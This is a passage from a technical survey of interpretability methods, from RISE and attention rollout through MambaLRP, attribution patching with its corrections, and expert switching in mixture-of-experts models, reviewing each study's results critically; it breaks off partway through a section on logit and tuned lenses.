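RISE, the random-masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs neither a grid of activations nor attention weights. Its masks are small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarged smoothly to the size of the image. With N masks M_i, the heat map is

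$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i)\, M_i$$

where f_c is the model's probability for class c and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel scores high if the class probability tends to be high when the pixel is visible.

RISE treats every architecture the same way, so an analyst can use it to compare models without changing the explainer. However, it is slow because it typically requires thousands of model runs per image.

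### The wafer-map audit

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, propose the native-readout hypothesis, which holds that the closer a method reads to the model's decision mechanism, the more faithful its explanations can be under a given test. They judge closeness by whether the method uses the operations that route information through the model, and by how finely it divides the image. Rollout on a ViT is close by both measures. They class Grad-CAM as indirect even on convolutional networks, because it reconstructs importance from gradients.

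Jia and colleagues tested the hypothesis on wafer maps, which are pictures of silicon wafers that mark each chip as working or defective. The dataset, WM-811K, has 172,950 labelled maps in nine classes, eight of them defect patterns such as a ring or a scratch. They resized the maps to 64×64 pixels and trained two convolutional networks (DenseNet121 and a ResNet18 with added attention modules), ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny from scratch. They trained each model with three random seeds and evaluated 198 test maps per seed, spread evenly over the classes. They made the heat maps with rollout for ViT-Tiny and with Grad-CAM for the other three.

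The table gives areas from the deletion test, where lower is better. Deleted pixels become zero, the background value in these pictures, except in the last column. The first column of numbers averages three seeds, and the others come from one seed per model.

| Model and method | Zero fill, three seeds | Zero fill, one seed | Random pixel order | RISE instead | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
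| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny with rollout had the lowest area under the deletion curve when deleted pixels were set to zero. Its worst seed (0.223) was well below the best seed of any other model (0.413), and it was also best in eight of the nine classes. On the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did no better than deleting pixels in random order. Its maps on ResNet18 had almost the same blob in the upper left corner for every wafer, and its maps on DenseNet121 also changed little with the input. Both sets of maps still scored well on stability under small changes to the input (0.83 and 0.89 out of 1) because they hardly depended on the input.

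This comparison changes both the model and the explainer, so by itself it can't show which one causes the gap. Differences in accuracy are an unlikely cause. ViT-Tiny was the weakest classifier, and a weak classifier might rely on fewer pixels, but the ranking stayed the same on the 140 test maps that all four models classified correctly.

The RISE results suggest that Grad-CAM's failure comes from the method rather than the models. RISE gives areas between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four models, so each model depends on pixels that a heat map can find, and Grad-CAM failed to find them. RISE and the deletion test both black out pixels, which may inflate RISE's lead over rollout but doesn't explain why the areas are so similar across the four models.

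Jia and colleagues also held the model fixed and changed the explainer. Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, close to the 0.480 of a random order. The last layer's attention weights scored 0.367, averaged over three seeds, which suggests that much of rollout's advantage comes from combining layers. They attribute about 42% of the gap between rollout and Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks to reading attention directly and 52% to combining layers. The 42% depends on the ViT-Tiny Grad-CAM score, which may be an artefact. They took the Grad-CAM map from the last transformer layer, and their example for one wafer is blank, as it would be if they read the patches after the final attention step. A blank map ranks pixels arbitrarily, so the score is weak evidence about Grad-CAM at an earlier layer.

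For a 64-pixel image, the last grid has only 2×2 cells in Swin-Tiny and in the standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121, while ViT-Tiny has 16×16 patches. A map with four independent values cannot trace a scratch, so the poor scores may reflect the tiny images more than a general weakness of Grad-CAM on convolutional networks.

Jia and colleagues used Swin-Tiny to separate the effect of architecture type from the effect of where the model combines evidence. Swin-Tiny computes with attention but ends in a spatial grid, so they predicted that Grad-CAM would suit it. They take its intermediate score of 0.440 as support, but that is only slightly better than the 0.475 of a random order. On the insertion test, Swin-Tiny's map was no better than random (0.448 against 0.453). The wafer results show that Grad-CAM can run on Swin, but they are weak evidence that it works well there.

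A smaller experiment on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products, supports the prediction better. The images were larger (256×256 pixels), the models were pretrained on ImageNet, and the task was to tell good products from defective ones. Grad-CAM beat RISE on Swin-Tiny (0.509 against 0.709), as it did on both convolutional networks, while rollout lost to RISE on ViT-Tiny (0.770 against 0.656). However, the experiment used only one seed, and RISE did poorly on most models, so beating it doesn't show much. ViT-Tiny's rollout maps overlapped most with the real defects but had the worst deletion score, which is another case of plausibility not matching faithfulness.

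The ranking on wafers also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred them instead of setting them to zero, both convolutional networks ranked above both transformers. The order within each pair stayed the same, although their abstract calls the change a reversal. They suggest that the classifier can still recognise a small cluster of defects after blurring, which lowers the ranking of maps that mark small spots precisely. They report random-order scores only for zero filling, so it is unclear whether any of the maps does better than chance when pixels are blurred.

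Jia and colleagues recommend choosing Grad-CAM for models that end in a spatial grid and rollout for models with global attention and a classification token, then checking the result against a random order and RISE. The check is essential because someone following the rule alone would have chosen Grad-CAM for the two networks on which it did no better than chance.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

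Rollout assumes that attention weights show what influenced a prediction. Researchers began debating this assumption in recurrent models, before vision transformers existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text models in which a recurrent network processes the words and a single attention layer takes a weighted average of its outputs. They found that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance. They could also shuffle the weights, or search for very different ones, and often leave the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither set can be the reason for it.

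Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each example while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention. They partly succeeded, but the new weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On some datasets, replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones barely reduced accuracy. Attention is unnecessary for those tasks, so they are poor tests of whether it explains predictions.

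Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "explanation". The existence of alternative weights counts more against attention as the only correct account of a prediction than as one informative account among several. In recurrent models, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words, so a high weight on the fifth word doesn't mean that the fifth word mattered. Transformers have the same problem because they mix information across positions in every layer. Rollout is an approximate attempt to undo this mixing.

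Later work has mostly replaced the general question with tests on particular models. Rollout's large lead over a random order on wafer maps shows that attention can carry information about what drives a prediction. On ordinary photographs, adding gradients helps, as the method of Chefer and colleagues does. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) masked pixels in ImageNet pictures and measured the area under a small ViT's accuracy curve. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, where lower is better, averaged raw attention scored 20.7, rollout 20.6 and the method of Chefer and colleagues 15.4. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, where higher is better, the scores were 40.8, 43.5 and 48.1. Stefani and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison on medical images by Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek, in which the method of Chefer and colleagues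 was more faithful than rollout and LIME. It is therefore better to combine attention weights with other information, such as gradients, than to use them alone.

### Artefact tokens in vision transformers

Attention maps of large vision transformers often have bright spots in empty background, such as a patch of plain sky. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced many of these spots to a few unusual tokens whose vectors have norms (lengths) roughly ten times those of ordinary patch tokens. These tokens appear mainly at patches that resemble their neighbours and so contain little information of their own.

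Darcet and colleagues trained probes on the tokens and found that the high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary patch tokens for recovering a patch's position and pixels, but better for predicting the class of the whole image. They interpret this to mean that the model discards redundant local information and uses the free space to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, called registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became cleaner. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) later achieved a similar effect without retraining, by moving the unusual activations to an added token while the model runs.

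These tokens no longer describe the image patches at their positions. A map that highlights a patch of sky may show the attention weights correctly, since the classification token does take information from that position, but a viewer who concludes that the model relied on the sky would be wrong. The same problem affects any method that places patch activations back on the picture, including Grad-CAM on a ViT. Plotting the norms of the patch vectors before drawing the map can reveal the problem with little computation.

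### Implicit attention in Mamba

Mamba has no attention weights to inspect, but Ali and colleagues show that an analyst can calculate equivalent ones. For a single channel, the model updates its recurrent state h and produces an output y at each position t:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Starting from an empty state and substituting each step into the next gives

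$$y_i = \sum_{j\le i} \tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = C_i\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar{A}_k\right)\bar{B}_j$$

Each output is a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs, as in attention. For example, if Ā is always 0.5 and B̄ and C are always 1, the third output is 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃. In Mamba, Ā, B̄ and C depend on the input, so the weights change from one image or text to another, as attention weights do.

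Unlike attention weights, the implicit weights can be negative and do not sum to 1. There are also far more of them. The smallest Vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix, while a transformer of similar size has three heads per layer. To apply rollout, Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels, add the identity and multiply across layers. Positive and negative weights from different channels can cancel out in the average. The formula for the implicit weights is exact for the state-space step, but a Mamba block also contains a short convolution and a gate that multiplies the output. If the gate is nearly zero, a large implicit weight has almost no effect.

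Ali and colleagues therefore also built a version that multiplies the implicit attention by gradients taken after the gate. On Vision Mamba, this version did best when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, where lower scores are better (16.6, against 18.8 for rollout and 17.3 for raw implicit attention). Rollout did best when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, where higher scores are better (41.9, against 39.6 for the gradient version and 34.0 for raw implicit attention). Gradients thus helped less consistently than on the ViT. Ali and colleagues caution that these scores compare methods on one model and do not show which model is easier to explain. Mamba scored lower than the ViT in most of the comparisons, including those where a low score is bad, and they suggest that it may react more strongly to blacked-out patches.

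Position also affects these maps. Vision Mamba processes patches in sequence, and patches near the classification token had more influence on it, on average across the whole test set. In versions that put this token in the middle of the sequence, a bright region near the middle may partly reflect the token's position. High-norm background tokens are another concern. *Mamba-Reg* (2024) found them in Vision Mamba, even in small models.

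More recent methods for Mamba adapt relevance propagation or follow each token's contribution through the layers. Stefani and colleagues report that LaTIM, which takes the second approach, produced more informative maps than implicit attention on translation and retrieval tasks.

### Comparison with human gaze

Stefani and colleagues compared heat maps from three architectures with eye-tracking records, using photographs of 200 bird species, chest X-rays and pictures of faces. The gaze data came from 25 people without expertise in birds for the bird photographs, one radiologist for the X-rays and 20 observers for the faces. The models were not trained on the gaze data. The team applied Grad-CAM and two variants of it to ResNet-50, the method of Chefer and colleagues to ViT-Base, and a form of relevance propagation to Vision Mamba. As in the wafer-map audit, the model and the explainer changed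 together, but this study used no common method, such as RISE, to separate their effects.

The table gives average correlations between heat maps and gaze on the test images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Model and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| ViT-Base, Chefer method | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
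| Vision Mamba, relevance propagation | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

A second measure, Jensen–Shannon similarity, compares how two maps distribute their total brightness and equals 1 for identical maps. On X-rays, Vision Mamba scored highest at 0.82, compared with 0.74 for Score-CAM and 0.48 for ViT-Base. Vision Mamba was also the least accurate of the three models on this task, at 63.55%, against 78.50% for ResNet-50 and 81.31% for ViT-Base. Stefani and colleagues conclude that its maps mark the right region but with the wrong intensities.

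The two scores don't establish that the region is right. If half of a gaze map is 1.5 times as bright as the average and the other half 0.5 times, an even map has a similarity of about 0.95 with it. Adding faint random noise to the even map would barely change the similarity and would give a correlation near zero. High similarity with no correlation can therefore come from a map with no information about location. The same caution applies to a ViT-Base whose pretrained layers Stefani and colleagues froze. Its similarity to the radiologist's gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65, which they count as an improvement, but its correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04 and its accuracy from 81.31% to 73.83%.

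Even a high correlation with gaze would show only that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. Stefani and colleagues say that resembling human behaviour does not make a combination of model and method better. Observers viewed the faces freely, without having to name an emotion, and looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while ResNet-50's maps highlighted the mouth and cheeks. A classifier that has to recognise happy faces may well rely on the mouth, in which case a faithful map should differ from the gaze record. Deleting the mouth and then the eyes, and comparing the drops in the class probability, would test this, but they ran no deletion test.

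## When a gradient predicts the effect of a change

A gradient describes how a model's output responds to an infinitely small change. Most questions about a model concern larger changes, such as deleting a word or overwriting the output of an attention head. Gradient methods answer them by assuming that the derivative at one point predicts the effect of a finite change. If f is the output, x the current input or activation and δ the change, the assumption is

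$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

The right-hand side is the first-order estimate. It is exact when f is linear between x and x + δ. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on how much the slope changes between those points. Take f(x) = x² at x = 3, where the derivative is 6. Moving to 3.1 changes f by 0.61, and the estimate is 0.6. Moving to 0 changes f by −9, but the estimate is −18.

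### Attributions that add up to the output

Gradient times input gives each input variable the score x_i ∂f/∂x_i, which is its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it. This score is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the variable were set to zero. For a linear model without a constant term, the scores add up to the output. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the score is 18, twice the output of 9.

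Integrated gradients avoids this error by averaging the derivative along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

If f is smooth along the line, apart from a few kinks, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For f(x) = x² with a baseline of 0, the average derivative between 0 and 3 is 3, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9, which equals f(3) − f(0). In practice, the analyst approximates the integral with a sum over perhaps 30 points, each of which needs its own gradient.

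Completeness constrains the total but not how the method divides it among the variables. A method that assigned the whole difference to one variable chosen at random would also be complete.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the layers, aims for a correct total by means of a conservation rule: the relevance scores at a layer's input must add up to the same total as those at its output. For a linear layer with inputs x_i and weights w_ij, the basic rule is

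$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

If y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, then y = 8, and the LRP rule assigns 2 to the first input and 6 to the second. Gradient times input gives the same scores here. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to adapt LRP to Mamba. It starts with gradient times input, finds the parts of the architecture where the total of the scores changes, and modifies the gradient there.

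### Gates and selection in Mamba

Each Mamba block multiplies the output of its state-space component by a gate, and both factors depend on the block's input. Call the factors a and b, so the product is y = ab. Gradient times input gives each factor a score of ab, so the scores add up to 2ab, twice the product. If a = 3 and b = 2, the product is 6 and each factor scores 6. Each score is correct on its own, because setting either factor to zero removes the whole product, but adding the scores counts the same 6 twice. If a signal passed through three such gates in a row, its relevance would grow eightfold.

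MambaLRP corrects this by treating half of the product as a constant when it computes the gradient:

$$y = 0.5\,ab + 0.5\,[ab]_{\text{constant}}$$

Each factor now scores 3, for a total of 6. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would also give each factor ab/2. The same doubling can occur in transformers such as Llama and Qwen, whose gated MLPs multiply two functions of the same vector.

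The activation function SiLU, y = xσ(x), multiplies its input by σ(x), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying SiLU's derivative by x gives a score of xσ(x) + x²σ′(x), which exceeds the output by the second term. At x = 2, the output is 1.76 but the score is 2.18. At x = −2, the output is −0.24 but the score is +0.18, which has the wrong sign. MambaLRP removes the second term by treating σ(x) as a constant.

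The selective state-space step, h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t with output C_t h_t, also multiplies quantities that depend on the input, because Mamba computes Ā, B̄ and C from the input. If B̄_t equalled x_t, for example, the term B̄_t x_t would be x_t², and gradient times input would give 2x_t², twice the term's value. MambaLRP holds Ā, B̄ and C at their values from the current run, which makes each step linear.

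Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the importance of each change by leaving it out. Their faithfulness score is the area under the output curve when they remove the lowest-ranked inputs first, minus the area when they remove the highest-ranked first. A higher score is better, and a random ranking scores about zero.

| Version | Held constant in the omitted rule | Movie reviews (SST-2) | ImageNet |
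|---|---|---|---|
| Full MambaLRP | – | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | σ(x) | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | Half of the product | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the state-space rule | Ā, B̄ and C | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The state-space rule matters most. For the gate, holding all of b constant gives a all the credit and conserves the total just as well, but it lowered the scores to 1.577 and 3.592. Conservation alone therefore doesn't determine which rule is best.

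With a small Vision Mamba on ImageNet, plain gradient times input scored −0.018, no better than chance. Integrated gradients scored 1.217, attention rollout 2.427 and the gradient-weighted implicit attention of Ali and colleagues 2.676, all well below MambaLRP. With a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on short medical biographies, gradient times input scored −1.434 and MambaLRP 7.083. The negative score means that removing the words gradient times input ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest. Stefani and colleagues also used MambaLRP as their form of relevance propagation for Vision Mamba in their gaze comparison.

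MambaLRP treats Ā, B̄ and C as constants, but they control what the model keeps in its recurrent state. If a token's main effect is to make the model discard earlier text, its score reflects what it writes into the state but not the deletion it causes. The scores divide up the output of a simplified model in which these quantities are fixed, so they don't directly predict what would happen if the token changed.

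### Attribution patching

The same assumption can speed up the search for important components inside a model. Activation patching needs a separate run for each activation it copies from a contrasting prompt. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If n is an activation and L a measure of the model's output, the estimate is

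$$\hat{\Delta}_n = \big(n(x_{\text{contrast}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

with the derivative taken in the original run. This needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

Kramár and colleagues rank the components by their estimated effects, then patch the top ones to measure the actual effects. Patching reveals which of these were overestimated. Underestimating a component is a more serious problem because the analyst may never test it.

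### Saturation and cancellation

A gradient can be close to zero even when a large change would have a large effect. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. If its input moves from −1 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 3, but the derivative at −1 is zero, so the first-order estimate is zero. If the input moves from 3 to −1, the derivative at 3 is 1, so the estimate is −4, while the true change is −3. When an analyst compares two prompts, the error therefore depends on which prompt they use to compute the gradient.

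Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, saturates more gradually. With two tokens, the weight on the first is σ(s), where s is the difference between their scores. At s = 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the derivative is 0.0025. If patching lowers s to 0, the weight falls by 0.4975, but the first-order estimate of the fall is 0.015, about 34 times too small. Kramár and colleagues found many such underestimates in Pythia-12B for queries and keys, the vectors attention uses to compute its scores.

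Their improved method, AtP*, calculates the new attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, then multiplies the change in weights by the derivative of L with respect to the weights. In the two-token example, it would use the true fall of 0.4975 and approximate only the part of the model after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For MLP neurons, a simpler precaution is to patch after the activation function instead of before it. The true effect is the same, but the estimate is usually better because the function no longer lies between the patch and the output.

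AtP* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component may raise the output by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −9.9 instead of −9, the total estimate is 0.1, so a 10% error in the indirect effect becomes a 90% error in the total. AtP* recomputes the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer's contribution set to zero, and averages the absolute values. If the −9.9 passes through a single layer, the estimate without that layer is 10, which raises the average so that the component no longer looks unimportant.

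The evidence for this explanation is mixed. For two of the three neurons whose estimates AtP* improved most, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if cancellation were the cause. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have caused its error, perhaps indirect paths with opposing effects.

Kramár and colleagues compared ways to approximate patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most influential components with less compute than the other approximations, and AtP* helped further. It did only somewhat worse on an unrelated pair of prompts, where patching is less precise. They recommend AtP* for a single pair of prompts. Over many pairs, cancellation tends to average out, so the attention correction alone is enough for attention components, and plain attribution patching is enough for neurons.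 For entire layers, they suggest real patching, since the effects of larger replacements are less likely to be linear. They evaluated how well the methods ranked components, not whether the estimated effect sizes were right.

### Second-order correction

A first-order estimate ignores curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

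$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the patched activation, and Φ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the change. Their correction adds the curvature term to the estimate. It does not require the full matrix, because one additional backward pass gives H multiplied by δ. For x² at x = 3 and a move to 0, the term is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, which corrects the estimate from −18 to the true −9.

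Zhang and Wang argue that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network, not the patched component's own activation function. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the gradient's prediction with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

For large changes, a single correction can be too small or too large. In the softmax example, the curvature at s = 6 is also nearly zero, so the corrected estimate is a fall of 0.059, while the actual fall is 0.4975. The multi-step version divides the change into K equal parts and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate becomes 0.488. If the curvature changes smoothly along the path, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

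The table shows some of Zhang and Wang's results for attention heads and other components. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the one about Mary and John described earlier. In the year task, the model has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one already in the sentence.

| Model and task | First order | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
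|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |

The correction worked well on names and years in most models. It barely helped on factual completion, where five-step errors ranged from 32% to 64% across five models. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error on the name task, and five steps brought it to just below the first-order error. The one-step version is therefore risky unless it is checked against a few real patches.

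With equal compute, the multi-step correction and integrated gradients tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang claim that integrated gradients is infeasible for models of 8 billion parameters or more because it takes about 25 GPU-days per task. But by their own count, five correction steps need as many backward passes as ten steps of integrated gradients (ten per attention head), and they ran the five-step correction on Llama-3.1-8B. The one-step correction has a clearer advantage on large models because it needs only two passes.

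They also propose a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In the softmax example the score is about 3, which clearly marks the estimate as unreliable. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components with a relative error above 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had an error that large. In GPT-2, the score flagged an attention head that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

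Zhang and Wang did not compare their second-order correction with AtP*, because the two methods score different units. Neither clearly replaces the other. AtP* computes one common nonlinearity exactly but treats the rest of the network as linear, while the second-order correction includes curvature from the whole network but can fail when the change is large.

### Jumps at a router

More steps can correct an estimate when the output changes smoothly or has kinks, as with a ReLU, but not when the output jumps. Suppose that when a token's score s is below 0, a router sends it to an expert that outputs 2, and when s is above 0, to an expert that outputs 5. If s moves from −1 to 1, the output rises by 3. The first and second derivatives at −1 are both zero, so the first-order estimate is 0 and the second-order correction adds nothing.

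Integrated gradients does not help either. The derivative is zero everywhere on the path except at the threshold, where it does not exist, so the average is 0 however many points the analyst samples. The scores add up to 0 instead of 3, and completeness fails. Xu and colleagues give the general formula for a path f(t) that is smooth except for jumps at points τ_j:

$$f(1)-f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \big[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\big]$$

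Gradient methods estimate the integral and miss the sum, which is also why they do not suit decision trees.

A real MoE model mixes several experts, so a switch replaces only part of the layer's output. When another expert's score passes that of the lowest-ranked chosen expert, the two scores are equal at the switch, so the new expert gets roughly the same weight as the one it replaces. The layer's output jumps by that weight times the difference between the two experts' outputs. The jump is small if the weight is small or the two outputs are similar, so its importance in practice has to be measured.

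### Expert switching in Qwen3.6 and Gemma4

Xu and colleagues measured the problem in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B on 158 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). At the last position of the prompt, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in one, two or three chosen layers. They measured how much this changed the gap between the reference answer's score and that of its strongest competitor. To apply gradient methods to such a swap, they gradually blended the old expert's output into the new one's. They computed derivatives at points along this blend, letting routers in later layers reselect experts at each point.

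They tested the cause of the errors on 24 of the questions, with 32 combinations of two or three replacements for each. In one set of runs, the experts used in later layers could change. In the other, those layers kept their original experts, but the weights on the experts could change. The table shows the results for the five-step second-order method. Recall is the share of the five most influential combinations that the method ranked in its own top five.

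| Measure | Qwen3.6, free | Qwen3.6, fixed | Gemma4, free | Gemma4, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 0.0553 | 0.000249 | 0.1215 | 0.001385 |
| Average size of the true effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |
| Recall | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

Fixing the later layers' choice of experts reduced the prediction error by about 99% on both models, and the error fell on every question. The effects kept 91.2% of their original average size on Qwen and 92.8% on Gemma, so the error did not fall merely because there was less to predict. When the later layers could choose experts freely, at least one of them switched experts in 91.5% of the combinations on Qwen and 83.5% on Gemma.

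Increasing the number of derivative steps from five to twenty made little difference. On eight combinations per question, Qwen's error fell from 0.05692 to 0.05691 and Gemma's from 0.11515 to 0.11344. The formula for jumps predicts this. In the softmax example, by contrast, five steps removed nearly all the error. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Nguyen in which integrated gradients did not add up to the measured response of an MoE model, and holding the experts fixed reduced the gap.

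Fixing the experts before using gradients changes the effect being measured. The average effect size stayed similar, but individual effects differed between the free and fixed runs by an average of 0.0583 on Qwen and 0.1233 on Gemma. These differences are almost the same size as the five-step method's errors with free expert choices, which suggests that switching between experts caused most of its error.

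To predict the effect with free choices, Xu and colleagues estimate the contribution of switching separately:

1. Run the unmodified model and record the router scores and the outputs of candidate experts, including those the model did not choose.
2. Use derivatives to estimate how the replacement shifts the scores at later routers.
3. Apply the model's real selection rule to the shifted scores, layer by layer, and estimate the effect on the answer scores.
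4. Repeat the calculation with the later experts fixed, and subtract the result.
5. Add the difference to the one-step second-order estimate.

In the two-expert example, this method would have the outputs of both experts. If it correctly predicted that the score crosses the threshold, it would add the missing 3. It does not use measured effects to tune the prediction.

The next table gives the average error on all 158 questions, with 13 replacements or combinations per question. The first column of numbers shows the error from always predicting no change.

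| Model and questions | No change | First order | Five-step second order | With switching estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0676 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 |
| Qwen3.6, SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0557 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 |
| Qwen3.6, HLE | 0.0768 | 0.0357 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 |
| Gemma4, MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1478 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 |
| Gemma4, SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0975 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 |
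| Gemma4, HLE | 0.2757 | 0.1031 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 |

The first-order estimate has at most about half the error of predicting no change, so gradients are informative in these models despite the jumps. Adding the switching estimate lowers the five-step method's error by 60% to 63% on Qwen and by 22% to 47% on Gemma. On the 24-question set, recall of the most influential combinations rose from 63.3% to 79.2% on Qwen, a gain of 15.8 percentage points with a standard error of 6.5. On Gemma it rose from 78.3% to 83.3%, but the standard error of 4.5 points is nearly as large as the gain.

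The results cover two models, three layers in each, and the scores for a single next token. They do not show whether a replacement changes the model's answer or how it affects longer text. The improvement over the five-step method also depends on numerical precision. The main experiments used 32-bit numbers. In earlier measurements on the MMLU-Pro questions with the 16-bit format BF16, the improvement was only about 6% on Qwen and 14% on Gemma.

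The largest practical obstacle is computing time. For 32 combinations on one Qwen question, preparing the switching estimate took 67.3 seconds and the second-order estimates took another 44.3, whereas running the edited model on all 32 took 2.33 seconds. On Gemma, the figures were 68.9, 10.7 and 2.10 seconds. The preparation is needed only once per question, but testing more combinations would not make the method competitive, because the second-order estimates alone take about 19 times as long as direct runs on Qwen and five times as long on Gemma. For expert replacements like these, running the edited model is the better choice because it is faster and gives the true effect.

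## Where a model keeps information

Before running an edited model, an analyst has to decide where to edit it. In a transformer, the usual place is the residual stream. Recurrent models also keep information in a recurrent state, and diffusion language models keep some of it in the unfinished text.

### Residual stream, recurrent state and unfinished text

Each residual stream vector in a transformer belongs to a layer and a token position. Mamba and RWKV also have these vectors, but they pass information from earlier tokens to later ones through a recurrent state. Each state belongs to a layer and a point in the text, such as "layer 10, after token 50". Mamba layers also use a short convolution to pass on information from nearby earlier tokens.

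A masked diffusion model runs the whole network at every denoising step, so an activation is identified by its layer, position and step. In the basic procedure, each step passes only the sequence to the next step, which recomputes all activations from it.

### Logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

The final scores depend on the vector h_l at any layer l and on the updates that later modules add to it:

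$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k\ge l} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

Here F_k is the update from module k, and W_U is the model's output matrix. The logit lens drops the sum, as if the remaining modules added nothing. The tuned lens first applies its affine map for that layer, with matrix A_l and offset b_l:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_l), \qquad \text{TunedLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

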